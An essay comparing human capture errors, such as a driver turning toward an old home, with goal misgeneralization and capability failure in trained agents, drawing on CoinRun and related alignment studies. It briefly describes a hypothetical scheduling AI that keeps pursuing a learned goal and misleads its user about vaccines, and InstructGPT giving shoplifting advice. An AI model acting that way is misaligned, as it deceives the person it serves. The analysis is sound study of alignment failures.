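# Are human capture errors goal misgeneralization or capability failure?

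## What a capture error is and what the two labels mean

A capture error is a slip in which a familiar routine replaces the less familiar action a person intended. AI researchers describe a failure that looks similar, called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from capability failure, in which the system cannot act competently in the new situation. It is not obvious which of the two a capture error resembles more, or whether it closely resembles either.

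A driver who has recently moved leaves work at the usual time, intending to go to her new house. She knows where it is, since she set out from it that morning. The routes to the new house and the old one are the same for the first two miles. When she reaches the junction where they split, she is thinking about a meeting and turns left toward the old house, as she did every weekday for six years. She signals before the turn, slows for a cyclist and stops at a red light. She remembers that she has moved only when she pulls up outside the old house and sees a stranger's car in the drive. *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* opens with a very similar case, in which someone gets into the car intending to drive to a new office but is distracted and follows the route to the old one.

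In the errand case, a driver means to stop at a shop on the way home but drives straight home. Versions of this case are common in the literature. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) meant to drive to the fish store and ended up "home, fishless". Mylopoulos (2021) uses a grocery store in *Oops! I Did it Again*. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes nearly the reverse, recounting a trip that began towards the lab but still reached the grocery store, after the driver realised that it was Sunday and that the store was the goal.

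For the driver with an errand, only that day's intention is new, and driving straight home will be right again tomorrow, while for the driver who has moved, the old route will be wrong from now on. The psychologist Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, lists two separate conditions that make this kind of slip likely. One is a change of goal that calls for a departure from a routine, as in the errand case. The other is a change in local conditions that calls for a modified version of a familiar sequence. The moved-house case fits the second condition better, although one could argue that a new address is itself a new goal.

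### Slips, mistakes, routines and captures

Norman defines a slip as an error in which a person does something they did not intend. This is too broad, and the philosopher Mylopoulos narrows it by excluding several cases. Someone who planned to take the rubbish out after dinner but lies on the couch with a book may have changed their mind. A pedestrian who is lost in thought when the light turns green has failed to act on an intention, but has not carried it out wrongly. A novice gymnast who attempts a first cartwheel and produces a handstand was not doing anything routine. A golfer with the yips, whose wrist jerks on an easy putt, is probably paying too much attention to the movement, whereas people slip when they pay too little. A slip is then an action that departs from what a person intends at that moment, in something they know well how to do, and both drivers' errors fit this definition.

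In a mistake, by contrast, the intention or the plan is wrong. Reason separates the two by asking whether the actions went as planned and, if they did, whether they achieved what the person wanted. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula for a patient with kidney trouble and writes down exactly the dose it gives has made a mistake. Norman also excludes errors in choosing goals and making decisions from slips. His boundary is a little untidy, though, because he counts as slips some errors in which a person misreads the situation and then does what would suit the situation they think they are in. His main example is someone who types a command into a text editor that is in text-entry mode.

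A routine is a practised sequence of actions that runs with little attention once started. Norman, for example, needs only to intend to drive home. He then steers, brakes and turns as the road requires without specifying each action, and can talk to a passenger or listen to the radio. A routine needs attention again only at critical points. Reason adds that this inattention helps the skill work, and that it would be unwise to concentrate on your feet while running downstairs two steps at a time.

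A capture error happens when the intended sequence of actions runs close to a better-practised one and the practised one takes over. Norman writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior". His examples include William James's absent-minded man who goes upstairs to change for dinner and gets into bed, and a person counting photocopied pages who goes from ten to "Jack, Queen, King" after a spell of card playing. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* later includes intruding behaviour that is more salient, as well as behaviour that is more practised. Reason calls the same thing strong habit intrusion and puts it at about 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips. That share deserves some caution because collected reports contain only the slips somebody noticed. Norman, who went through roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection,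 points out that people never detect some of their slips.

### Two ways for a trained agent to fail

The two AI labels come from work on systems that learn, and the simplest setting for them is reinforcement learning. The designers write a reward, a rule that awards points for some outcomes and may deduct them for others, rather than writing out what the system should do. During training the system acts, and a learning algorithm uses the reward it receives to adjust the numbers inside it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the system observes into actions. In this field "agent" often just means the system that acts and doesn't imply that it has wishes.

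A policy can reflect only the situations it was learned in. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones where the policy is later used. Generalizing means continuing to work well after such a shift. Goal misgeneralization and capability failure are two ways a policy can fail to do this.

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The rest of the level varied, so the agent had to learn to jump and dodge in general rather than memorise a sequence of moves. When the researchers then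 put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, it still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" called for the same behaviour and earned the same points, so the reward favoured neither. Moving the coin meant that the two goals called for different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one its designers set. Here, the designers' intended goal was the coin. The misgeneralized goal, which the behaviour actually fits, was something like moving right. The phrase "appears to" is open to interpretation, and Langosco and colleagues support it with a formal test of whether behaviour is directed at a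 goal.

Capability failure is the less surprising outcome. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues say an agent's capabilities have failed when it dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a clearer example in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which they call capability misgeneralization. Their agent lives in a simulated three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it learns by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

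The same agent can also fail in the other way. Shah and colleagues restored its normal view and replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this bot around the obstacles, losing points throughout. So each label describes a failure in a particular situation, and both can apply to the same system. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation; otherwise, they count it as a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues do not have this condition.

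Researchers distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure partly because they expect different harm from each. In the world of spheres, an agent that stands still or acts at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that follows the wrong bot ends far below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an agent skillfully pursuing a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

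The closest thing to an official definition of goal misgeneralization is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines goal misgeneralization as a training failure in which a system "learns a goal consistent with its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data". A broader entry, out-of-distribution failure, covers any failure to perform an intended function in conditions absent from training. It applies to both the stuck agent and the CoinRun agent.

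Bengio and colleagues also use the moved coin to illustrate goal misgeneralization, but they describe the result a little differently, saying that the agent "navigated to its original location instead". Langosco and colleagues had tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end or just moving right, and their results fit moving right better. The distinction hardly matters in a video game, but it does for a driver, who could be heading for the old house or just repeating the old turns.

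### Why the driver seems to fit both

Langosco and colleagues explain goal misgeneralization in their abstract with an agent that continues to avoid obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. That could also describe the driver who has moved. She keeps her lane, stops at the light and, if we take the old house as her destination, makes no wrong turn. Her skills have not broken down as those of the agent with the flipped view did. Reason describes strong habit intrusions in general as intact, well-organised sequences that belong to an activity other than the intended one.

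Yet the driver had the right goal. If someone had stopped her at the junction and asked where she was going, she would presumably have named the new house. She failed to act on that goal, which sounds like a capability failure if the relevant capability is acting on an intention at a busy junction while thinking about a meeting. Mylopoulos likewise treats slips as failures to implement an intention, but insists that people know very well how to do the things they fail at. That second point suggests goal misgeneralization, or at least something other than incompetence.

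Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what something, "e.g. a human or an AI system", can do and how well, in specific conditions. This definition is meant to cover people, but it doesn't settle whether the driver's error was a capability failure, because the answer may depend on which conditions one picks. She can drive to the new house without trouble when she is attentive, but she evidently did not when she was distracted on that road.

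We also can't sort the cases by how much harm they do. In 1982, a double-decker bus in Wales lost its top deck under a low railway bridge, and six people died. The driver had taken the route he normally drove in a single-decker. Reason counts this as a strong habit intrusion, the same kind of error as getting into bed before dinner. He stresses that an error's consequences depend largely on the circumstances, whatever psychological process caused it.

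Which label fits the driver, if either does, depends on several narrower questions. This order works best because the later questions make little sense without some answer to the earlier ones.

1. Whose goal counts as the intended one? For the CoinRun agent it is the designers'. Nobody designed the driver, and though her own intention is the obvious candidate, choosing it needs a reason.
2. Did something she had learned fail to carry over to a new situation? The moved-house case at least contains a lasting change. In the errand case the road, the shop and the house are all where they were.
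3. Was the right action within her reach at the time?
4. Does the behaviour have a goal at all? She may have been making for the old house, or she may have been running through a series of turns that happens to end there. If it was the turns, one also has to ask whether a habit of that sort can count as having a goal.
5. Which part failed: her belief about where she lives, her intention, or the control that should have kept the intention in force at the junction?
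6. What happens next? The driver sees a strange car and turns round. The CoinRun agent has passed the coin and is still running right.

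## Whose goal sets the standard

We can say that a system pursued the wrong goal only if we know which goal was right and which system we are judging. In work on trained agents, both are usually obvious. For example, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and the agent is the system that ran past it. Neither is obvious for the driver who has moved, and it is easy to switch to a different goal or system partway through the argument without noticing.

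### The standard for a trained system

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives, following earlier work by Ortega and others. The ideal objective is the good behaviour the designers have in mind, or their "wishes". The design objective is the "blueprint" they use to build the system, such as CoinRun's rule that a coin earns 10 points. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system actually does, which for the CoinRun agent is something like moving right.

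Researchers speak of outer misalignment when the scoring rule doesn't match what the designers want, so that a system can score very well while doing badly by their wishes. They speak of inner misalignment when the system's behaviour doesn't match the scoring rule, and Shah and colleagues put goal misgeneralization in this category. Strictly speaking, then, the intended goal in their definition is the one in the scoring rule, not whatever the designers were hoping for.

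The choice between the two standards can change the verdict. InstructGPT is an early language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. This is plainly a failure by the standard of what the designers wanted. But the people who rated answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred this kind of answer. If so, the model did what its training rewarded, and Shah and colleagues would not count the case as goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

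Both the wishes and the blueprint lie outside the trained system. In another of their examples, an agent moves around a grid, earning a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster runs into it. It can also pick up shields, which protect it but earn no points. One agent trained only on short episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and ended up with fewer apples than an agent that had trained on long episodes. Someone who didn't know the scoring might think it was good at collecting shields.

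Showing a system its score doesn't make the score its goal either. The agent in the world of spheres could observe the reward it had just received, and it still followed the wrong bot. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require the agent to have any inner representation of a goal, or any desire to pursue one.

If the standard has to come from a designer, the driver's closest equivalent is evolution. Langosco and colleagues use humans as an example, noting that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness while people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. This comparison is useless for classifying slips, though it may be fair for some purposes. By evolution's standard, it hardly matters which house the driver goes to, and most of what she did successfully that day would also count as failure.

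### The standard for a slip

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a more suitable standard in *Intention*, in a passage quoted in Frost (2012), *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the purchases, the mistake is in the record, but if the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. Anscombe calls the shopper's error a mistake in performance rather than in judgement.

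She also says that the list relates to what the man buys in the same way whether he wrote it or his wife gave it to him. His own list expresses an intention, and his wife's list works as an order. So a person can make a mistake in performance by a standard that someone else set. This seems to bring the shopper closer to the CoinRun agent, since a reward is a bit like an order.

But the shopper took the list and set out to buy what was on it. Suppose his wife had put it in his coat pocket without telling him, and he came home with a newspaper. She might be disappointed, but he wouldn't have made a mistake in performance. The CoinRun agent is more like this second man, because nothing it did counted as accepting the task of getting the coin. Frost draws a similar line between intentions and desires. Someone who desires to kill out of curiosity but doesn't act on it has made no mistake, and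 could make one only after deciding to do it.

The philosopher Santiago Amaya builds his account of slips on the idea of a performance mistake. In *Agency and Mistakes*, he proposes that an intentional action must at least satisfy the intention behind it to succeed. Some actions go wrong because of a faulty belief or desire, as when a man boards a plane to London, Ontario, because he thinks it is going to London, England. In a performance mistake, the person's beliefs and desires may all be sound, but the person errs in acting on them.

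One of Amaya's examples is someone who plans to have a milkshake at a burger place. At noon he leaves the office still thinking about a paper he is writing, walks out of habit to his usual salad bar, and realises what has happened only after he has eaten. There was nothing wrong with the plan, and the habit is a good one. A doctor might prefer the lunch he had to the one he planned. Amaya accepts that one can also judge an action by how prudent, moral or rational it is, but going to the salad bar was still a slip, because he didn't do what he intended.

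In *Out of Habit*, Amaya mentions a person who drives to their old place right after moving, then discusses a much more serious case. On 1 January 2009, the police officer Johannes Mehserle shot and killed Oscar Grant on a train platform in Oakland, California. According to Amaya's account, which draws on the court record, Mehserle warned Grant that he would use his taser but drew the gun from his right holster instead of the taser from his left. The prosecution argued that it was unreasonable to think he had confused the two, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Amaya concedes that the truth about Mehserle's state of mind may be somewhat different.

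Amaya contrasts this with two other police cases. In Chicago, an officer decided to tase someone he wrongly judged to be attacking him. In Honolulu, an officer got angry and tased a suspect for 30 seconds when the rule was 5. Both did something wrong, but neither slipped, because the first misjudged the situation and the second failed to restrain himself. If the account of Mehserle is right, his slip lay only in how he carried out the decision to use a taser. Amaya thinks the decision itself may well have been unjustified, but that is a separate question.

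Anscombe herself thought mistakes in performance were a rare exception, which Amaya disputes, pointing to how often people report them.

Freud would have objected that the driver's stated intention isn't her only goal. He thought slips reveal motives that people keep out of mind because they find them threatening, so perhaps she secretly wanted to go back to the old house. That is possible in a particular case, but habit is a simpler explanation. Amaya reports that when people slip, they tend to do something they have practised more than the right action, and the driver has gone to the old house every weekday for six years. Even if Freud were right about her, she would still have failed to do what she intended, and the hidden motive would only explain why.

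### The driver as a person and as a routine

The three objectives can also describe the driver, but they come out differently depending on what one takes the system to be.

| | CoinRun agent | Driver as a whole person | Her routine for driving home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes | Get the coin | Be at home this evening | Get her home after work |
| Blueprint | 10 points for a coin | Her intention to drive to the new house | Six years of evenings that ended well at the old house |
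| Behaviour | Moves right | Drives to the old house | Drives to the old house |

If we consider the driver as a whole person, her wish and her intention agree, but her action departs from her intention. Shah and colleagues place goal misgeneralization in that same gap. A mistake, unlike a slip, involves an earlier gap, between the wish and the intention. The physician with the wrong formula makes a mistake by faithfully following a bad blueprint, while the one who writes 5 instead of 0.5 slips in carrying out a good one. The distinction between mistakes and slips therefore corresponds fairly well to the one between outer and inner misalignment, which is probably part of why the comparison is so tempting.

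The two cases don't match completely, though. The designers' plan shaped the CoinRun agent before it ever met a moved coin, whereas the driver formed her intention long after she had learned the old route. More importantly, her intention is both the standard we judge by and part of what we are judging. The CoinRun agent fell short of someone else's goal, but the driver fell short of one she already had, so it is natural to say that she had the right goal and carried it out badly.

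If we called this goal misgeneralization, "the wrong goal" would mean only that her driving fits the old house as a destination. It wouldn't mean that she had the old house as her goal in the way that she had the new one. The definition might still seem to apply if we take her intention as the intended goal and she was capable of driving to the new house, because Shah and colleagues judge goals by behaviour and her driving fits a different goal.

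The driver presumably meant to go straight to the new house, so going to the old one first is a failure even if she turns round and arrives by seven. Frost accepts that someone who is still in the middle of doing something need not have made a mistake yet, but thinks this has limits. A shopper who has left the store without butter can't very well tell his wife that he isn't finished.

Now suppose the system we are evaluating is the routine. The driver trained it, in a loose sense, by driving the same way after work for six years and getting home each time. On the evening of the slip, it works as well as ever but takes her to a place that is no longer any use to her. The routine looks much more like the CoinRun agent, because the driver is something like an outside designer and the routine's behaviour still fits a goal she has given up.

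However, it is not clear what she trained the routine to do. If the standard was arriving at the old house, the routine has succeeded, and only her needs have changed. If the standard was getting home, it has failed, and the old house was a proxy for home, as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level was for the coin. Those six years fit both descriptions equally well, because the old house was her home throughout. So even someone who decides to judge the routine gets goal misgeneralization only if the standard was getting home.

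The errand case is even less promising. Driving straight home is exactly what the routine is for, so it made no error when judged as a routine. The drive was a mistake only because the person intended to run an errand on the way.

### Is the routine a system of its own?

There is a case for treating the routine as a separate system. Shah and colleagues intend their definition to cover any learning system, and it doesn't require an inner goal, so a rule that maps junctions to left and right turns might qualify whether or not habits contain goals. Felix (2020), in *Intellectualism about Knowledge How and Slips*, also finds two levels of know-how in a slip. The agent unconsciously applies one while intending to act on the other, and is under the illusion that she is doing what she intended. The driver at the junction fits this description well, but a person with two levels of know-how is still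 one agent.

Amaya argues that the routines behind slips are subservient to intentions, which is a reason to think that the routine is only a part of the person. These routines became habitual because they were acceptable ways of carrying out intentions of a certain kind, and only an intention of that kind sets them off. He contrasts them with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. Reading the word interferes whatever they intend, even when they know about the effect, whereas someone who notices that they are about to slip can usually stop.

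He finds support for this in the details of the Oakland case. Mehserle stepped back before he fired, which makes sense with a taser because tasers don't work at very close range. He also pulled the trigger only once, although police train to fire a gun two or three times. So his intention to use a taser seems to have shaped what he did even while he held a gun. This evidence is limited, since it comes from one contested case and either detail could have another explanation.

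The claim fits the driver who has moved, because she did intend to go home and the routine is one for going home. It fits some other capture errors less well. The person who counted pages as if they were playing cards was not trying to do anything that a habit from card games would help with, and the driver who headed for the lab on a Sunday was not trying to get to work. Some routines may start simply because the situation is familiar. That would make them more independent of the person's intentions than Amaya allows, but the only standard for their success would still be what the person, or whoever trained the person, wanted from them.

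Other people helped shape Mehserle's routine. According to the defence, he had practised with a gun for many hours and with a taser for only a few, and the officers couldn't bring their guns to taser training, so they never rehearsed with both weapons on their belts. If the routine is the system being judged, the police department has at least as good a claim as Mehserle to be its designer.

Amaya also distinguishes the standards for a performance from the standards for the process that produced it. A sensible process can work as it normally does and still lead to a performance that fails. This explains why both readings of the driver seem right. The routine may have worked normally even though the driver failed to do what she intended. These two statements conflict only if someone confuses the process with the performance.

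### Two goals in one CoinRun agent

Trained systems have parts as well, and the parts can conflict. The CoinRun agent's two main parts are an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. During training, the actor learns to make moves that lead to situations the critic rates highly.

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. So the actor's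 goal was what Langosco and colleagues call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic had learned to assign high value to a place by the wall instead of to the coin, and the actor had learned to move right instead of stopping at that place.

The actor was competently moving right, not trying to stop at the wall. Its behaviour looks like a capability failure only if one combines it with the critic's goal, so that the agent seems to have aimed for the wall and overshot it 114 times out of 114. If one judges the whole agent by the designers' reward, as Langosco and colleagues do, it is still a case of goal misgeneralization.

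The actor and critic are not a very close model of the driver and her routine. The critic has no part in choosing moves after training, whereas the driver got into the car because she intended to go home. Her intention was also correct, unlike the critic's value estimates. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. Such an agent would be a closer match, because part of it would rate the right outcome highly while its behaviour led to a different one. Their CoinRun experiment doesn't provide an example, though, because neither the actor nor the critic tracked the coin.

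Still, people can make the same error about the driver. Someone might start with her intention to go to the new house, switch to the routine to explain her turn at the junction, and conclude that she was really trying to get to the old house. She would deny this, and the only evidence for it is the route she took. Or they might notice that the routine can't get her to the new house and conclude that she didn't know the way, even though she had set out from there that morning.

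## Whether the error is a failure of generalization

Goal misgeneralization is a failure to generalize, so the label fits a capture error only if something the person learned used to work well and stopped working because the situation changed. Shah and colleagues look for a system that behaves well in training and then badly in a new setting, before any further training there. The driver who has moved seems to meet this description, at least if we judge her routine, but the errand case looks more doubtful.

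### Experience that fits two goals

During training, a learning algorithm looks for a policy that scores well in the training situations. If two policies score equally well there but would act differently elsewhere, which one the system learns depends on its inductive bias (the kinds of policy it learns more easily) and on chance. Researchers call such training underspecified, which is a different sense of the word from the under-specified intentions that Amaya discusses.

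Shah and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by weighting the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and it searches for weights that rank her choices first. Both times, Alice took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be a night flight. In one case it cost 7 units, while a night flight with one stop cost 4 and a day flight with one stop cost 8.

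Alice's real weights are −1 for price, −5 for stops and −3 for night, which give her flight a score of −10 and the others −12 and −13. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also rank her flight first, with a score of 9 against 1 and 3, and fit her other choice. But someone with these weights would like expensive night flights. The assistant that learns them predicts her past choices correctly, then books the worst flight on the next list.

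The driver's six years of evenings were underspecified in this way, since "go home" and "go to the old address" recommended the same turns.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. First, the training must be varied enough for the system to learn skills that still work when circumstances change. Otherwise, it tends to memorise a sequence of actions that works only where it learned them. Second, there must be a proxy, meaning a goal that is correlated with the intended one during training but diverges from it later. Even when both prerequisites are met, the system may learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the proxy instead when the proxy is easier to learn or when progress towards it comes more often.

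The old address is clearly a proxy in this sense, and an easy one, since the driver can turn left at the junction without thinking about where she lives. It is less clear whether the case meets the condition about varied training. Over six years of traffic, rain and roadworks, she learned to handle a cyclist she had never seen before, but she always turned left at the junction. Her driving skill is general, but the turn may be the sort of memorised action that Langosco and colleagues contrast with a robust skill.

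### How much experience separates the goals

A little variation of the right kind in training can make a large difference to how an agent generalizes. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, changing how often the coin appeared in a random place instead of at the end of the level. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents were much less likely to run past it in the test, and placing it randomly more often helped further. The researchers normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2 per cent would be about 2,000 levels in which running to the end was the wrong thing to do.

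Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of variation. They placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. Varying the goal's position was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

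*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of when such a proxy can survive. It calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly by the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be how far a policy's average score may fall below the best possible and still count as good enough. If scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Whenever α is no larger than ε, such a policy can pass training and then fail in a world where distinguishing levels are common.

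This result shows only that the failure is possible, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive bias out of their analysis. But it does mean that the share needed depends on how thoroughly training eliminates small losses, so there is nothing special about 2 per cent.

Over six years, the driver made about 1,500 weekday evening trips home, and home was the old address every time. If she makes the wrong turn on her tenth evening after the move, she has already made nine trips on which home and the old address differed, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Her experience is no longer strictly underspecified, because "go to the old address" conflicts with those nine trips. But that goal still fits more than 99 per cent of her trips, so a routine that only has to be right nearly always could persist.

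Monster Gridworld, the game with apples, shields and monsters, also shows that an agent can fail to learn the right lesson from training that contains the relevant information. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent trained on 25-step episodes sometimes earned a point for eating an apple, but never for getting a shield. In principle, that was enough to work out that shields matter only while there are monsters. But monsters were almost always around, so an agent that always preferred shields also did well.

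In the 200-step test episodes, the monsters usually died out, because a collision with a shielded agent destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent's behaviour then fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

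### Learning a second address

These experiments mostly separate training from testing, whereas a driver never stops learning. Shah and colleagues address this in Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The agent keeps learning as long as it acts, and its training data at any moment are everything that has happened to it so far.

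At first the agent was so bad at chopping trees that getting better at it always increased its reward. Its experience therefore fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers set the regrowth of an empty forest to zero, the agent still drove the trees extinct and then had nothing left to learn from.

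On this way of counting, the driver's first evening after the move is a test of what she learned over six years, and by the next day that evening has become part of her training. So continued learning doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. But the two cases differ in what caused the change, since the agent's own success emptied the forest, while the driver's skill on the old route had nothing to do with her moving.

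The closest parallel in trained agents to a person learning a second address is an experiment by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a different one for another 3 million. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with a different training history. Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

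The agents' choices were fairly orderly. A single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Agents trained on two goals in sequence also kept preferences from the first, whether or not the goals shared a feature. For example, an agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds.

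When goals shared a feature, training on one also changed what the agent learned from the next. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more strongly than before, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the goals mattered in such cases, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

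Their model gives a simple reason for this. It treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until the total is high enough. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and the total must reach 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. When the goal changes to a red cross, red already contributes 0.5, so training adds the missing 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to 0.75 and cross to 0.25. Diamond keeps its 0.5, so the old goal is now worth 1.25 and the new one 1. The numbers are made up, and real agents learned crosses more readily than any other feature, but the example shows how an agent could learn a new goal well and still favour the old one if it met both.

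The driver's trips to her old and new addresses have much in common, including the end of the working day, the first two miles and the thought of going home. If her learning worked in the same way, practising the new route would mostly strengthen what it shares with the old one, and she would be slow to learn the right turn at the junction.

There are two reasons to be cautious about comparing the agents to the driver. In the simple version of the model, training never offers the old goal and the new one together, while the driver faces both roads every evening and loses time if she picks the wrong one. Also, Brown and Young found that the old goals resurfaced in mazes the agents had never trained on, whereas the driver now passes her junction every day. On the second task itself, the agents' reward often fell when the goal changed but then recovered quickly.

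The experiment used toy mazes and one type of network, with a single training run for each history. The evidence that earlier training matters is stronger than the evidence that its order matters. The full model had a prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error was 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal, but only 0.153 for one that ignored the order of the goals.

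### A driver who knows that she has moved

The CoinRun agent was not told that the coin had moved, although the coin was visible on the screen. The driver chose her new house, packed the boxes and woke up there that morning, so it seems odd to say that she failed to generalize to a change she knew about.

A system can know what its user wants and still show goal misgeneralization, at least in the sense Shah and colleagues intend. They imagine an AI system that arranged Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, the system knows that she would rather have video calls, but it keeps booking restaurants because that is the goal it learned. The example is hypothetical, so it illustrates what the definition covers but isn't evidence of how real systems behave.

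Still, the scheduler differs from the driver in using its information to pursue the wrong goal. In the imagined dialogue, it even misleads Alice about vaccines to get her to the restaurant. The driver would hardly argue with a passenger who reminded her that she had moved. She also knew her new address as soon as she moved, without having to make a wrong turn first. She gives it to the bank and could direct someone there.

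The driver's experience as a whole was never underspecified in the way the routine's was. She had probably lived somewhere else before the old house, and had certainly heard of people moving, so she had plenty of reason to think of home as the place where one lives rather than a particular building. Most of what she learned therefore carried over to the new situation, but a habit acquired on one stretch of road did not. The driver mostly did not fail to generalize, although the routine did, with some qualification.

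### An errand is not a new situation

In the errand case, only that day's intention is new, so even the routine is operating in familiar conditions. If the case counted as a distribution shift just because that errand on that evening had never occurred before, every evening would be a distribution shift, and requiring one would exclude nothing.

A better comparison is a policy that receives a goal as an input, along with what it observes, much as the driver sets out with a plan for the evening. Such a policy may still fail to use its goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) study this problem in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. They trained policies on recordings of behaviour that had no goals attached. A standard way to supply a goal is to take one moment in a recording, pick a situation that arose later, and treat it as the goal from that moment on.

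The policy can learn from the goal only if the goal helps to predict the recorded action. The conditional mutual information I(A; G | S) measures how much, on average, learning the goal G reduces uncertainty about the action A when the current state S is already known. Zhou and colleagues prove that this quantity never rises as the goals lie further in the future. It falls when different paths lead to the same place. For example, a robot can move three objects in six different orders and end with the same arrangement, so knowing the final arrangement does little to help predict which object it moved first.

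Zhou and colleagues then tested the policies with a planner that supplied a series of nearby goals. Policies trained to copy the recorded actions did much worse if their training goals had been mostly distant, even though the test goals were just as near as before. The drop was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning. In both groups, training on distant goals made the actions depend less on the goal and more on the current situation. They could improve performance by pushing a policy's sensitivities towards those of a policy trained on near goals, which suggests that the weak response to goals was part of the cause.

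To calculate the same quantity for a driver with errands, suppose she turns off for the shop on one evening in 50, drives straight on otherwise, and always does what she intends. Knowing her intention then removes only about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about which way she will go, compared with one bit if she had errands on half of all evenings. A routine formed with one errand in 50 evenings could ignore her intention and still be right 98 per cent of the time.

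This is only an analogy, since rare errands differ from distant goals. But Zhou and colleagues also mixed unrelated goals into the training, which lowers the same quantity more directly, and again the policies became less sensitive to their goals. The policies failed on nearby goals even when training had included goals at that distance, so such failures don't require a new situation. "The action didn't depend enough on the goal" describes the errand case better than "the goal generalized wrongly".

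### Three wrong turns in twenty

The driver who has moved doesn't go to the old house every evening. Suppose she goes there first on 3 of her first 20 trips home, and that each trip scores one point if she drives straight to the new house and zero if she doesn't.

The formal definition used by Langosco and colleagues requires that, on average over the policy's trajectories in the new environment, reward is low and behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal than like a fixed response. A trajectory is one complete run, such as a drive home. On a bad evening the driver's reward is 0, so that trip taken alone fits the description if it looks like an effort to reach the old house. But her average reward over all 20 trips is 0.85 out of 1, which is hard to call low, although the definition sets no threshold.

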